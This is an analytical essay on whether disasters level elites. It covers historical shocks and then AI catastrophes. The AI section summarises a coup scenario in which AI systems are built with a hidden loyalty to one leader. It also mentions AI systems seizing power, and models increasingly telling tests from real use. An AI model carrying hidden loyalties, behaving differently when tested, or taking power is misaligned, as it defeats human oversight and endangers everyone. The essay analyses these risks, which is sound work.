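The size of a disaster seems to be a poor guide to what happens to the elite. "The elite" here means whichever group each case concerned, and for modern countries it means the richest 1%. The Chinese landlords lost their fields to a party that had won a civil war, and the slaveholders lost the people they owned because a Northern army had beaten theirs. The English landlords faced no such enemy during the Black Death of 1348, but they lost income too. The nobles of Venice and Genoa kept their share of wealth through plagues that were nearly as deadly.

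| Shock | What the elite lost | Main mechanism | The poor | What came back, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek palaces, c. 1200 BC | Palaces, offices, control of labor | Collapse of the system that supplied their income | Population roughly halved; living standards unclear | Rich burials after about 250 years |
| Western Rome, 5th–7th centuries | Distant estates, rents, offices | Loss of courts, markets and protection | Taller, but with worse houses and goods | Roman levels of inequality after more than 1,000 years |
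| Black Death, 1347–52 | Part of their rents and land | Scarce labor, divided estates | About half died; survivors' wages rose in most of western Europe | Inequality rose again after a century or so |
| Italian plagues, 1630 and 1656 | Many lives, little property | Entail and flat wages prevented leveling | Died in large numbers, gained little | No lasting fall |
| Thirty Years' War in Germany, 1618–48 | Buildings, workshops, livestock | Destruction | Many died of plague and war | Inequality rose again from about 1700 |
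| World wars, 1914–45 | Foreign assets, bonds, after-tax income | Inflation, taxes, controls, unions | Millions died; many survivors gained pay and rights | High top shares in the US by 2005, not in France or Japan |
| Russian revolution, 1917 | Nearly all property | Confiscation | Gained land, then lost it; famine | Extreme inequality after about 80 years, with new owners |
| Chinese land reform, c. 1950 | Land, status, access to schooling | Confiscation and class labels | Gained land, then lost it; famine | The old families' lead, in the grandchildren |
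| Emancipation in the US South, 1865 | Three-quarters of average wealth | Abolition of the property itself | Freed, but mostly landless | Most families' standing among white Southerners, by 1940 |

The last column mixes two kinds of return, because historians can track inequality across a whole society in some cases but only the fortunes of particular families in others.

### Four conditions that recur

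In nearly all the cases where elites lost heavily, at least one of four things was true: their wealth depended on a state or on claims that somebody had to enforce, labor became scarce, rulers needed ordinary people to fight, or a rival took power and wanted what the elites had.

How much an elite depended on the state can be judged by what it would still have owned if nobody had enforced its claims. A Mycenaean king would have had his palace and whatever was in its storerooms. A Roman senator would have had the estates he could reach, and a Russian bondholder would have had only paper certificates. A landowner in southern Gaul who lived near his tenants and had a bishop in the family could have kept a good deal. But dependence makes an elite vulnerable only to the loss of the particular thing it depends on. Phoenician merchants, for example, depended on trade but kept their harbors and ships.

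Labor shortages helped workers only where employers had to compete for them. Workers gained much less where employers could act together or use force, as in Egypt, eastern Europe and Mexico, or where demand for labor fell too, as in Italy after 1630.

Mass armies gave ordinary men bargaining power, but the men could lose it after the war, as they did in Italy and Germany between the world wars.

A particular elite is most likely to fall when it faces a hostile rival, though its fall may not make society more equal. The Vandals only transferred Roman estates to new owners, while the Bolsheviks abolished the kind of property that had made the old owners rich.

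Payne (2019), in a review of *The Great Leveler*, proposes that Scheidel's four shocks leveled societies because each gave more power to the lower strata. Plague made workers scarce, and the world wars made states dependent on soldiers and factory hands. Payne adds that the revolutions in Cuba and Vietnam redistributed property with far less violence than the Russian one, which suggests that expropriation rather than bloodshed caused the leveling. Payne's explanation fits plague and mass war well, but it fits wartime Japan poorly, since the military government there cut top incomes sharply after dissolving the independent unions. Payne also concedes that state collapse may be the best case for Scheidel's emphasis on violence, partly because ancient evidence for other causes is thin.

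### The financial crisis, Covid-19 and civil wars

The four conditions come from the cases they are supposed to explain, so we should expect them to fit those cases. Trying them on other shocks is a fairer test.

The 2008 financial crisis hit the rich hard at first. According to the economist Emmanuel Saez's figures from American tax records, the average real income of the top 1% fell by 36% between 2007 and 2009, compared with 12% for everyone else. Over the next three years the top group's income grew by 31% and everyone else's by 0.4%. The ratio between the two was therefore 28% lower in 2009 than in 2007, but only 6% lower in 2012. De Zwart (2019), in *The Global History of Inequality*, notes that the American income Gini rose slightly between 2007 and 2016. Scheidel agrees that the crisis had no lasting effect on the top 1%.

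Wealth became less equal even during the crash. In the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances, the median family's net worth fell by 39% between 2007 and 2010, while the average, which depends mostly on the rich, fell by 15%. Many middle-class families had most of their savings in a mortgaged house. If a house worth $200,000 has a $150,000 mortgage, a 20% fall in its price wipes out 80% of the owner's equity, compared with 20% for an owner with no mortgage.

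None of the four conditions held. The government rescued the largest banks and continued to enforce contracts, so most financial claims kept their value or regained it. Unemployment reached 10%, so there was no labor shortage. Nobody raised a mass army, and no rival confiscated anything.

Covid-19 killed far fewer people than the great plagues. The World Health Organization estimates 14.9 million more deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021, about 0.2% of the world's population, and many of the dead were past working age. Scheidel forecast that the pandemic would widen existing gaps in the short term, and repeated this to Stanford News (2020).

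He was partly right. The World Inequality Lab estimates that billionaires' share of the world's household wealth rose from just over 2% at the start of the pandemic to 3.5% in 2021, as central banks cut interest rates and share prices soared. World Bank economists estimate that the pandemic raised the global income Gini by 0.007, mainly because poorer countries suffered larger losses. Within countries, income inequality changed little, rising in some and falling in others.

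American wages did not move as Scheidel predicted. Employers struggled to find staff as the economy reopened, and pay rose fastest in the worst-paid jobs. The economists David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew calculate that this reversed about a third of the increase since 1980 in the gap between high and low wages. Labor was scarce because many people had retired early or changed jobs and government payments kept demand high; deaths contributed little. So a labor shortage can raise low wages without a large fall in population. But the rich gained much more from rising share prices than they lost by paying higher wages.

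Ordinary civil wars tend to make incomes less equal. Çağatay Bircan, Tilman Brück and Marc Vothknecht compared countries between 1960 and the early 2000s and found that a civil war raised the income Gini by about 0.02 on average, and that the effect peaked about five years after the fighting ended. Farmers lose animals, markets and schooling, while commanders and well-connected traders can profit from smuggling, seized land and reconstruction contracts. Elites often face rivals in these wars, but the rivals usually want to take over property such as mines rather than abolish private ownership of it. The Russian and Chinese civil wars were unusual because the winners had a program for taking property from a whole class.

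These results are consistent with the four conditions, but they are an easy test of them. In 2008, for example, every condition was missing, so almost any theory of this kind would have predicted that the rich would recover. Egypt, Mexico and interwar Italy are more informative because a condition was present and the elite still held on. These cases suggest that a shock levels elites only if they also lose control of the laws and the force they could use to protect themselves.

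### Cases chosen by their outcome

Scheidel collected falls in inequality and looked for violence behind them. Hoyer (2018), in *Pulling a Little Optimism Out of a Very Grim Account*, admires the range of evidence but thinks a systematic test would also have to show that societies which stayed unequal had escaped violent shocks, and that violent shocks consistently led to leveling. De Zwart adds that Scheidel never defines how large a fall has to be to count. Scheidel gives about 230 pages to death and destruction and about 40 to peaceful leveling, which leaves plenty of room for cherry-picking.

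The problem is especially serious for predictions about future disasters. Suppose history contains 500 violent shocks and 20 large falls in inequality, and 19 of the falls followed a shock. Violence then accounts for 95% of the large falls, much as Scheidel says, but fewer than 4% of the violent shocks led to one. Predicting whether the next disaster would bring down the rich requires the second percentage, which nobody has calculated. Calculating it would require a list of all large wars, epidemics, revolutions and collapses, including the many that didn't change inequality, with reliable inequality figures before and after each.

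Scheidel can fairly reply that he claimed only that violence was necessary for leveling. One clear case of leveling without violence would count against that claim more than any number of wars that did not reduce inequality.

Hoyer also thinks Scheidel credits violence with leveling that institutions caused. Scheidel himself attributes the leveling during the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33 mainly to forced collectivization rather than the famine. In Japan, the occupation authorities rewrote the rules on taxes, labor and property, so Hoyer asks whether the war or the reforms caused the leveling. Top incomes had collapsed before the reforms, which points to the war as the cause, but they fell largely because of wartime controls on dividends and rents, which were also government policies.

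If institutions are the direct cause, a country might adopt them without a catastrophe, and Hoyer ends by hoping so. Scheidel answers that people had advocated such policies for years before the wars without success. He describes mass war as the catalyst that put them into practice in northern Europe. Hoyer asks why, in that case, the greater violence in western and southern Europe did not produce more equality there than in Scandinavia.

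### Peaceful declines

Several countries seem to have become much more equal without a large violent shock. The economist Roberto Iacono points to Finland between 1850 and 1900 and Norway between 1892 and 1914, and argues that Scandinavian unions grew mainly out of changes in working life and owed little to war. Finland is a weaker example because a famine killed about 8% of its people in 1866–68. But the epidemics Scheidel counts as levelers killed a much larger share, and famine does not usually enrich the poor.

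Chile is a more serious challenge. De Zwart, using data from Milanovic's *Global Inequality*, reports that Chile's income Gini fell from 0.60 to 0.45 between 1870 and 1900. That is almost twice the fall in Italy's wealth Gini after the Black Death, though income and wealth are not directly comparable. Inequality then rose until the 1930s and fell by a similar amount by 1970. Chile took valuable nitrate fields from Peru and Bolivia in a war in 1879–84, but on Scheidel's theory a successful war of conquest should have enriched the elite. The nineteenth-century figures are reconstructed from occupations and estimated incomes, so their exact values are uncertain.

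In fourteen Latin American countries, the Gini coefficient for income after taxes and benefits fell from 0.49 to 0.44 between 2000 and 2010. Scheidel considers this too modest to change his conclusion, and it is small compared with the effect of the world wars on top incomes in Japan. But it took only ten years and caused no deaths. Whether it counts as a large leveling depends on how large a fall is required, which Scheidel never specifies.

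Scheidel replies that earlier declines in Latin American inequality, in the 1950s and 1960s, were brief, and that inequality in the region generally rose between 1938 and 1970. This reply is weak because he accepts brief levelings as evidence when they followed violence. De Zwart notes that Bolivia's 1952 revolution, one of Scheidel's positive cases, reduced inequality only temporarily. Portugal became much more equal during the Second World War although it stayed out of the fighting, and Scheidel writes that the reasons "remain to be explained".

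His broader defense, which Hoyer quotes, is that violent shocks "have invariably dwarfed any known instances of equalization by entirely peaceful means". If the Chilean figures are even roughly right, "invariably" is too strong. A milder version is well supported, because the largest falls, such as those after the Russian revolution and in wartime Japan, did come with mass violence, and peaceful examples of that size are hard to find.

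Governments can also stop inequality from rising, which matters as much to the people concerned but does not show up as leveling. In Germany, the Gini coefficient for income before taxes and benefits rose from below 0.4 in 1970 to above 0.5 in 2010. After taxes and benefits, it stayed at about 0.3.

### Irarrázaval's measure of what elites could take

*The Hidden Great Levelling* (Irarrázaval 2026) argues against Scheidel's pessimism. It rejects the usual measures and looks only at the surplus, the part of national income left over once everyone has enough to stay alive. If *t* is the top 1%'s share of all income and *f* is the fraction of income needed for subsistence, the top 1%'s share of the surplus is (*t* − 0.01*f*) / (1 − *f*). The 0.01*f* term removes what the top 1% need for their own subsistence.

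The top 1% receive 29% of income in Chile and 19% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so Chile is far more unequal by the ordinary measure. But subsistence takes up 65% of income in the Congo and 3% in Chile. The Congolese elite's share of the surplus, meaning income above subsistence, is therefore (0.19 − 0.0065) / 0.35, or 52%, compared with 30% for the Chilean elite.

Across 48 countries, the top 1% received on average 18% of income in 1820, 20% in 1920 and 18% today. Over the same period, their average share of the surplus fell from 53% to 40% and then to 19%. Taxes and benefits account for only a tenth of this decline, and Irarrázaval thinks workers' growing bargaining power explains much of the rest. *Equality and Development* (2025), a World Inequality Lab paper, supports the general picture. It finds a strong positive association between equality and development since 1800, although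 an association cannot show which caused the other.

This is weaker evidence against Scheidel than it may seem, because about 21 of the 34 percentage points came after 1920, a period that includes the Second World War and most communist revolutions. The top 1% also did not fall in the ordinary sense. They became far richer by keeping the same share of a much larger total income, while everyone else's income above subsistence grew even faster. But the measure shows a lasting change that top income shares miss. Those shares have returned close to their level before the Second World War, while the top 1%'s share of the surplus is still half what it was then.

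By the same arithmetic, impoverishment may not have leveled elites. Milanovic estimates that average income in the former Roman world in 700 was 1.15 times subsistence, which leaves only 13% of income as surplus. If the top 1% had received 10% of all income, an unremarkable share, they would have held about 70% of that surplus. A society can therefore look equal after a collapse even though its elite takes most of the surplus.

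### Kemp's case that collapse helped ordinary people

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, asks how the poor fared in absolute terms. In *Goliath’s Curse* (2025), he defines societal collapse as a fairly rapid and lasting breakdown of government, economy and population together. He argues that most early states were systems of domination, and that people have mistaken the elite's disaster for everyone's. The surviving accounts come largely from people who worked for rulers. An inscription in one Egyptian governor's tomb describes all of Upper Egypt starving after the Old Kingdom fell. But in *The rewards of ruin*, Kemp finds no archaeological sign of mass death there, and commoners' graves became richer.

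His main physical evidence is height. Mycenaean kings averaged 172.5 centimeters and their peasants 166.1, and men across the eastern Mediterranean were taller after the Bronze Age states fell. He also cites a review of 28 premodern states, where inequality averaged more than three-quarters of the maximum possible. People who already lived near subsistence had little to lose when such a state disappeared, and they no longer had to pay its taxes.

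The Roman evidence fits Kemp's argument less well. *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire* (Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk, 2019) combines the lengths of four arm and leg bones from more than 10,000 skeletons into one index of body size. Body size was lowest in the late first century AD and grew much faster from the fifth century, as Kemp's argument would predict. But it had begun to recover in the second century, long before the western empire fell. Wages, meat consumption and housing also improved as Romans got shorter and declined as they got taller.

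Jongman and colleagues think disease is the most likely explanation, and that crowded cities and busy trade routes helped spread it. If so, the end of Roman rule made people healthier by emptying the cities, and lighter taxes may have mattered little. Kemp also mentions disease, but he emphasizes predatory states more. The animal bones are evidence against his view, because people who kept more of their harvest and ate better should have left more bones. Scheidel has argued that later Romans ate fewer but larger animals, though the breakdown by species does not support this.

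Burial customs may also have skewed the sample. Many early Romans cremated their dead, perhaps the rich more than the poor, so the tallest people may be missing for those years. Jongman and colleagues doubt that this could explain the whole trend.

Kemp's modern example is Somalia, whose government collapsed in 1991. He reports that almost every measure of quality of life later improved, and by more than in neighboring countries. The old regime had been unusually predatory, so there was room for improvement. But measurements taken years later leave out the people who died in the famine of the early 1990s, probably more than 200,000.

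He also argues that some of the overall population losses archaeologists infer may really be migration. Syria's civil war, for example, killed around 656,500 people and displaced about 14 million. This is a good reason to distrust the highest ancient death tolls, but collapse still harms refugees, who lose their homes and livelihoods.

Kemp also accepts that elites did not always suffer most. In *Goliath's Curse*, he writes that an aristocrat in southern France would have noticed little of Rome's fall except a change in who collected his taxes.

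Kemp does not expect a modern collapse to leave people better off. States now have about 10,000 nuclear warheads, and a failure in one part of a connected world can spread quickly to the rest. Many governments also do far more for their citizens than ancient ones did. Under what Kemp calls the Somalia-Denmark rule, the more helpful a state is and the more people rely on it, the worse its collapse will be. A Danish pensioner needs a working payment system, a pharmacy and food from strangers, while a peasant in 500 could go on farming without an emperor.

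The rule is about how much people would suffer and doesn't settle who would lose the larger share. Rich Danes also depend on the state, because shares, bonds and bank deposits have value only while somebody honors them. So a collapse could ruin them and still leave the pensioner worse off than any Roman peasant.

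## AI catastrophes that resemble the historical shocks

Four kinds of AI catastrophe short of extinction resemble historical shocks: a pandemic that AI makes easier to start, a war between great powers, a breakdown of finance and infrastructure, and a seizure of power by AI systems or by a few people who control them. In this section, "the elite" means the richest people alive now and the people who run governments and large companies.

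The broadest forecasts come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a report on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) in May and June 2026. The survey covered the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert puts this chance at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the figures are 1% and 2%. These figures include extinction, so the chance of a catastrophe that leaves survivors is somewhat lower. The forecasts do not separate rich victims from poor ones, so any estimate of who would lose more has to rest on the historical cases.

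### A pandemic

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, finds that general-purpose AI can provide expert-level laboratory instructions and details about pathogens. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. It is still unclear how much the need for materials and equipment limits novices.

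In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The forecasts were for 2028, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models*, a summary of the same study. Over a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% if the yearly risk stayed at 0.3%, and about 14% if it stayed at 1.5%.

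The nearest historical cases are the Black Death and the Italian plagues of the 1600s, but they killed a far larger share of the population. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would kill about one person in 80,000, too few to affect wages anywhere. In the simple land-and-labor economy used earlier for the Black Death, even the death of 10% of all workers would raise wages by only 4% with an elasticity of substitution of 1 and by 9% with an elasticity of 0.5. Those gains are at most about a sixth of what the death of half the workers would bring. A pandemic could therefore be the deadliest disaster in modern history and still cost employers little in higher wages.

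The rich would probably also die at a lower rate. Venice's ruling nobles died at about half the general rate in the plague of 1630. A rich family today can leave a crowded city, stop work for a year and pay for private doctors, though it would still have to wait for a vaccine to be developed. Its property would pass to its heirs through wills and trusts, much as entail kept Italian estates together. Share prices might crash, but they also crashed in early 2020, and billionaires were far richer a year later. Unless the death toll came close to that of the Black Death, the elite would probably lose proportionally less than everyone else.

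### A great-power war

In late 2025 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and forecasters from 72 countries. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40% of them expected a world war within ten years, and 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities of the events. The respondents were not blaming AI for such a war, but AI could still contribute to one. The forecasting panel ranked autonomous and AI-assisted weapons just behind infrastructure errors and cyberattacks as likely causes of a major AI disaster.

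The obvious parallel is the world wars, which cost the rich a great deal of money, mostly through lost foreign assets, inflation, taxes and government controls. A war over Taiwan would threaten AI fortunes from the first day, because factories there make most of the world's advanced chips. Each side would also probably freeze the other's investments.

Owners of AI companies would also have to worry about the government taking control of them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, points out that governments nationalized factories or took control of them during major wars, and expects AI companies to become entangled with the security state even in peacetime. But an owner can lose control of a company without losing the wealth in it. Carvalho's example is Henry Ford, who switched from making cars to making bombers. The American government paid for the bombers, and the Ford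 family kept the company. Britain likewise paid owners in sterling for the American shares it took from them. Japanese owners did much worse under wartime controls, inflation and the occupation's property tax.

Wartime taxes and inflation also take time. The steep rise in top income tax rates around the First World War took seven years. A war that ended within weeks would give governments little opportunity to tax anyone. A nuclear war could destroy the capitals and financial centers where much of the elite lives, so the usual pattern, in which young conscripts die and older investors survive, might not hold. In a long conventional war, the rich would probably lose a larger share of their wealth than other people but be less likely to die.

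### A breakdown of finance and infrastructure

The forecasting panel also estimated the chance that, by 2050, AI will cause a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters, and 35% among the public. Respondents most often expected such a disaster to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same skill to repair software, and the report reached no conclusion on whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

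Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. Even that would be only about 0.2% of annual American economic output, too little to bring down a state. A collapse like that of the Greek palaces or the western Roman government would require payments, courts and policing to fail across a whole country and stay down, and none of these forecasts includes the odds of that.

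Whether the rich or the poor would lose more depends on how long the failure lasted. The poor would lose more in the first few weeks. A family with no savings needs its next wage or benefit payment to buy food, while a billionaire with frozen accounts still has houses, full storerooms and people willing to extend credit. If order returned, the billionaire's wealth would recover, as billionaires' fortunes did after 2008.

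After several years, shares would be worth less than farmland. Ownership records might well survive, since banks and companies keep copies in many places, but legal title did not help Russian landlords in 1917 once the police had gone. Someone with a farm or a well-stocked warehouse close to home would resemble a landowner in southern Gaul, while someone with investments in many countries would be more like a senator in Rome. The elite could therefore lose a larger share of its wealth while the poor lost more lives, particularly in countries where, as Kemp warns, people rely heavily on the state.

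### A seizure of power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. Dictators today need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI could remove this obstacle in several ways. A president might demand military robots that put presidential orders above the law. The chief executive of an AI company might have its systems build later systems with a hidden loyalty, which armies and ministries would then install without knowing about that loyalty. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons or hack into other people's systems.

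There is no good estimate of how likely this is. Forethought calls the risk significant without giving a number. The forecasting panel's median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That could also happen without a coup or any help from AI. The International AI Safety Report, which used evidence from before December 2025, judged that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities to seize power on their own. It added that they were improving in relevant areas and that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often.

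Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely people to plot a coup. They already belong to the elite, so a coup would begin as a fight within it. This fits the historian Peter Turchin's claim, in *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, that discontented masses need organized "counter-elites" who have broken with the regime to make a revolution. The winners would have more reason to fear rival companies, generals and senators than ordinary workers, so people near the top would be in the most danger at first.

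Past conquerors and revolutionaries often spared members of the old elite because they needed them, as Theoderic needed Roman senators and the Bolsheviks needed the tsar's officers. In Forethought's scenario, the new ruler could replace everyone with loyal AI systems, including the allies who had helped with the coup. If so, the elite might lose even more of its position than it did in the Russian revolution. The new ruler might still let rich people keep their money, as the Vandals let some Roman owners keep their land, but the rich would have no way to force the ruler to do so.

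Carvalho cites the Japanese samurai as an elite that lost its position when technology made its skills unnecessary. After the Meiji restoration of 1868, conscripted peasants with rifles could defeat the best swordsmen in the country. The government later replaced the samurai's hereditary stipends with bonds, which inflation soon devalued.

### What a share is worth without enforcement

Many of the largest fortunes today consist mostly of shares in one or two companies. On November 5, 2026, investors sold technology shares heavily, partly because they feared that a new Congress would restrict data centers. EconoTimes' *AI Stock Selloff Cuts $185 Billion From Bloomberg Billionaires Index* (2026) reports that the world's 500 largest fortunes lost $185 billion that day. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, lost $15.1 billion, or 9.1% of his fortune, and had $150.9 billion left. Nvidia's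 share price fell by 9.3%, so nearly all of his fortune must have been in the company. Rahman's *How much big tech firms that signed Trump AI deal lost* (2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by only 4.4%.

This was an ordinary market fall, not a catastrophe. Nvidia had the same chip designs, engineers and customers on November 6 as two days before, but investors now expected the companies to make and keep less profit.

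A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits. Suppose a share will pay its owner $1 next year, the payment grows by 4% a year, and investors want a return of 7%. The share is then worth 1 / (0.07 − 0.04), or about $33. Three-quarters of that value comes from payments more than ten years away. The owner will receive those payments only if, for decades, customers keep paying the company, managers pass on the profits, courts compel managers who refuse, and the government leaves the shares alone.

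Now suppose investors come to believe that each year there is a constant chance *q* that a government or a usurper will take the shares without compensation. If they still want an average return of 7%, the share is worth (1 − *q*) / (1.07 − 1.04 × (1 − *q*)).

| Yearly chance of seizure | Value of the share | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $33.33 | |
| 1% | $24.50 | −26% |
| 3% | $15.85 | −52% |
| 10% | $6.72 | −80% |

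A 3% yearly chance of confiscation is enough to halve the fortune's value before any confiscation happens. A real market might react more or less strongly, but the example shows why a fortune in shares can disappear faster than a Roman estate. A senator who feared the Vandals could still harvest his estate's olives that year. Prewar Russian bonds are a closer parallel, because their value also depended entirely on whether a government would honor them.

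Spreading wealth across many assets protects against only some dangers. A person who owns shares in a thousand companies can withstand the failure of one, but all thousand depend on courts and property law. Holding assets in several countries protects against one bad government, unless the countries go to war and freeze each other's assets.

Ordinary people also own shares, mostly through pensions. International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026) describes fund managers checking how much of their money depended on AI companies. Suppose a founder has 95% of her wealth in shares and a teacher has 30%, and all shares fall by 60%. The founder loses 57% of her wealth and the teacher 18%, so wealth becomes more equal. But if the founder started with $10 billion, she still has $4.3 billion, while the teacher may have to delay retirement.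 The founder would have to lose nearly everything to drop out of the elite, which probably requires confiscation or a long collapse.

### Whether wealth would buy safety

A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes without supporting argument that bunkers, islands and guards will save billionaires in most disasters, though not if AI sets out to exterminate humanity. History supports part of this claim, since many rich Romans, Russians and Chinese escaped abroad, although most of them had to leave their land behind.

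*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI able to replace human workers would entrench people who are already powerful. At present, money cannot easily buy top talent. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000 and founded the rocket company Blue Origin that year, yet SpaceX, which started later and had less money for most of its history, overtook it. If anyone could pay for equally talented AI workers, a poorer rival could no longer win by attracting better people. Carvalho fears that elites who no longer needed other people would retreat into "isolated palace households" and let public institutions decay. Both arguments depend on the rich keeping their property, which a war, a collapse or a coup would put in doubt.

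In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026), the blogger Fernando Borretti denies that AI's owners would keep their wealth. He imagines an economy in which AI does all the work. The owners contribute nothing and command no army, so their wealth consists of legal claims that the state has agreed to respect. In a war for survival, the state would arrest them and take their companies, and the AI systems would go on working for the state. Today a government that seizes companies frightens away the people who create wealth, but in this economy it would lose nothing by expropriating owners it did not need.

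Borretti's argument depends on his claim that the rich have little political power. He admits that he probably cannot prove it in one post, and offers no cases. He also says that threatened states have always expropriated the powerless rich. But Britain and the United States fought two world wars without confiscating their largest companies, and mostly taxed the owners instead. The large confiscations in Russia and China came after a party hostile to the rich had taken power. This history is better evidence for his view that property depends on the state than for his prediction that the elite's own government would seize it.

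Writers similarly disagree about what AI systems would do if they held power themselves. *On Owning Galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that property rights always rest on force, and that a far more powerful AI would no more respect human contracts than the Spanish respected the Aztecs' claim to their gold. The economics writer Guive Assadi disagrees and, in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), suggests giving AI systems property of their own. He argues that they would then leave human owners alone, even if they had no use for human labor, because seizing human property might disrupt the capital markets that the AI systems also relied on. In *The case for AI property rights*, he adds that every complex economy that works depends on secure property.

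The history only partly supports Assadi. New rulers usually want secure property, but they can seize it first and secure it afterward. Geiseric's followers held the land they confiscated around Carthage for about a century. The Aztec example is also less clear than it looks, because the Spanish let many native nobles keep land and rank in return for help in governing. An AI system that could govern without human help would not have that reason to let elites keep what they own.

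In a reply to the LessWrong post, a commenter who is apparently the blogger Scott Alexander argues that money could keep its value if AI systems go on following rules that companies and governments have approved. One reason he gives is that the people in charge are rich and want to preserve the existing order. But he also quotes the AI 2027 scenario, in which even the richest tycoon remains "below the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". Another commenter compares that circle to the barbarian lords who replaced the Roman patricians. In both accounts, the rich could keep their fortunes but lose their place at the top.

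Something similar happened to European landowners without any catastrophe. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, also on LessWrong, describes how aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Within two centuries, factory owners and others who had started with much less had overtaken them. A commenter objects that many nobles' descendants are still very rich, and the English surname records also suggest this, but those descendants no longer run the country.

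A coup is a more immediate danger for the people who run countries and AI companies. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support safeguards against one, because they cannot know in advance who would win. Very few people can win a coup, and rivals have reason to remove anyone strong enough to attempt one.

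## Where the analogy with AI fails

In nearly every historical case, landlords, employers or rulers needed ordinary people to work, pay taxes or fight. Plague and mass war reduced inequality mainly by increasing that need. If machines could do most jobs, the need would shrink, and a similar shock might leave the rich unharmed or even richer. In this section, "the elite" means the owners of the machines and the people who command the state.

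### Labor scarcity when machines can replace workers

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that Piketty was wrong about the past when he claimed that inequality tends to grow until something like a large war interrupts it. A worker can use only so many tools, so as the rich accumulated tools and buildings, each one earned less and the workers who used them earned more. Capital's share of income in developed countries has therefore mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. Trammell and Patel expect this correction to stop once robots can use the tools in place of workers.

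This would change the effects of a disaster like the earlier plague example, in which half the workers and half the owners died. Suppose the owners have machines instead of land, and the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 2. Output then equals (0.4 × √machines + 0.6 × √workers)², where both start at 1. The wage rises by 17%, but each surviving owner has twice as many machines and earns 65% more, so the ratio of an owner's income to a worker's grows by 41%.

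If machines could replace workers perfectly, output would be 0.4 × machines + 0.6 × workers. Each worker would add the same amount no matter how many others had died, so wages would not rise.

| Elasticity of substitution | Wage | Income per owner if half the owners die | Income per owner if no owners die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +56% | −22% | −61% |
| 2 | +17% | +65% | −18% |
| 5 | +7% | +86% | −7% |
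| Perfect substitutes | 0% | +100% | 0% |

The last column describes an elite that can isolate itself from a pandemic. If there were perfect substitutes for workers, members of this elite would lose nothing, however many workers died.

Machines also wear out, unlike land. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), savers pay for new machines only if they expect a minimum return. A plague would leave too many machines for the remaining workers, so returns would fall and owners would stop replacing some machines. Machines per worker and wages would then drift back toward their old levels. At the rule-of-thumb depreciation rate of 5% to 10% a year, much of the workers' gain could disappear within a decade or two, whereas English workers kept theirs for generations after the Black Death. This difference does not depend on AI, so a plague would probably have a weaker leveling effect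 than the Black Death even in today's economy.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI can do any job if it has enough computing power. Once AI does all the work that growth depends on, total output is what computers produce plus what people produce. A person earns at most what it would cost to have a computer do the same work, so wages no longer depend on how many workers there are.

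Suppose that in such an economy computers earn 95 out of every 100 units of income and workers earn 5. If a plague kills half the workers, total income falls to 97.5 and the survivors' wage stays the same. If a war destroys half the computers but spares the people, the owners' income falls from 95 to 47.5 and the wage still doesn't change. A disaster would now reduce inequality by destroying data centers, not by killing workers. If it destroyed so many that people had to take over essential work again, wages could even rise.

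### How completely machines would have to replace people

Trammell and Patel predict that labor's share of income will fall to almost zero. Economic Forces calls this a knife-edge case, because it requires either that machines replace people perfectly in every task or that capital keeps growing without limit. Rapid progress also makes last year's machines obsolete, so investors demand higher returns and stop accumulating capital sooner. Capital's share might instead settle at 60% or 70%. Capital also does not yet easily replace labor in the American economy, according to a review of 2,419 estimates that Trammell and Patel themselves cite.

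This disagreement matters less for disasters than for the long-run distribution of income. In the plague example, the gap between owners and workers stops narrowing at an elasticity of 1. According to Economic Forces, it is plausible that AI will push the elasticity above 1, and any value above 1 would reverse the effect of the Black Death.

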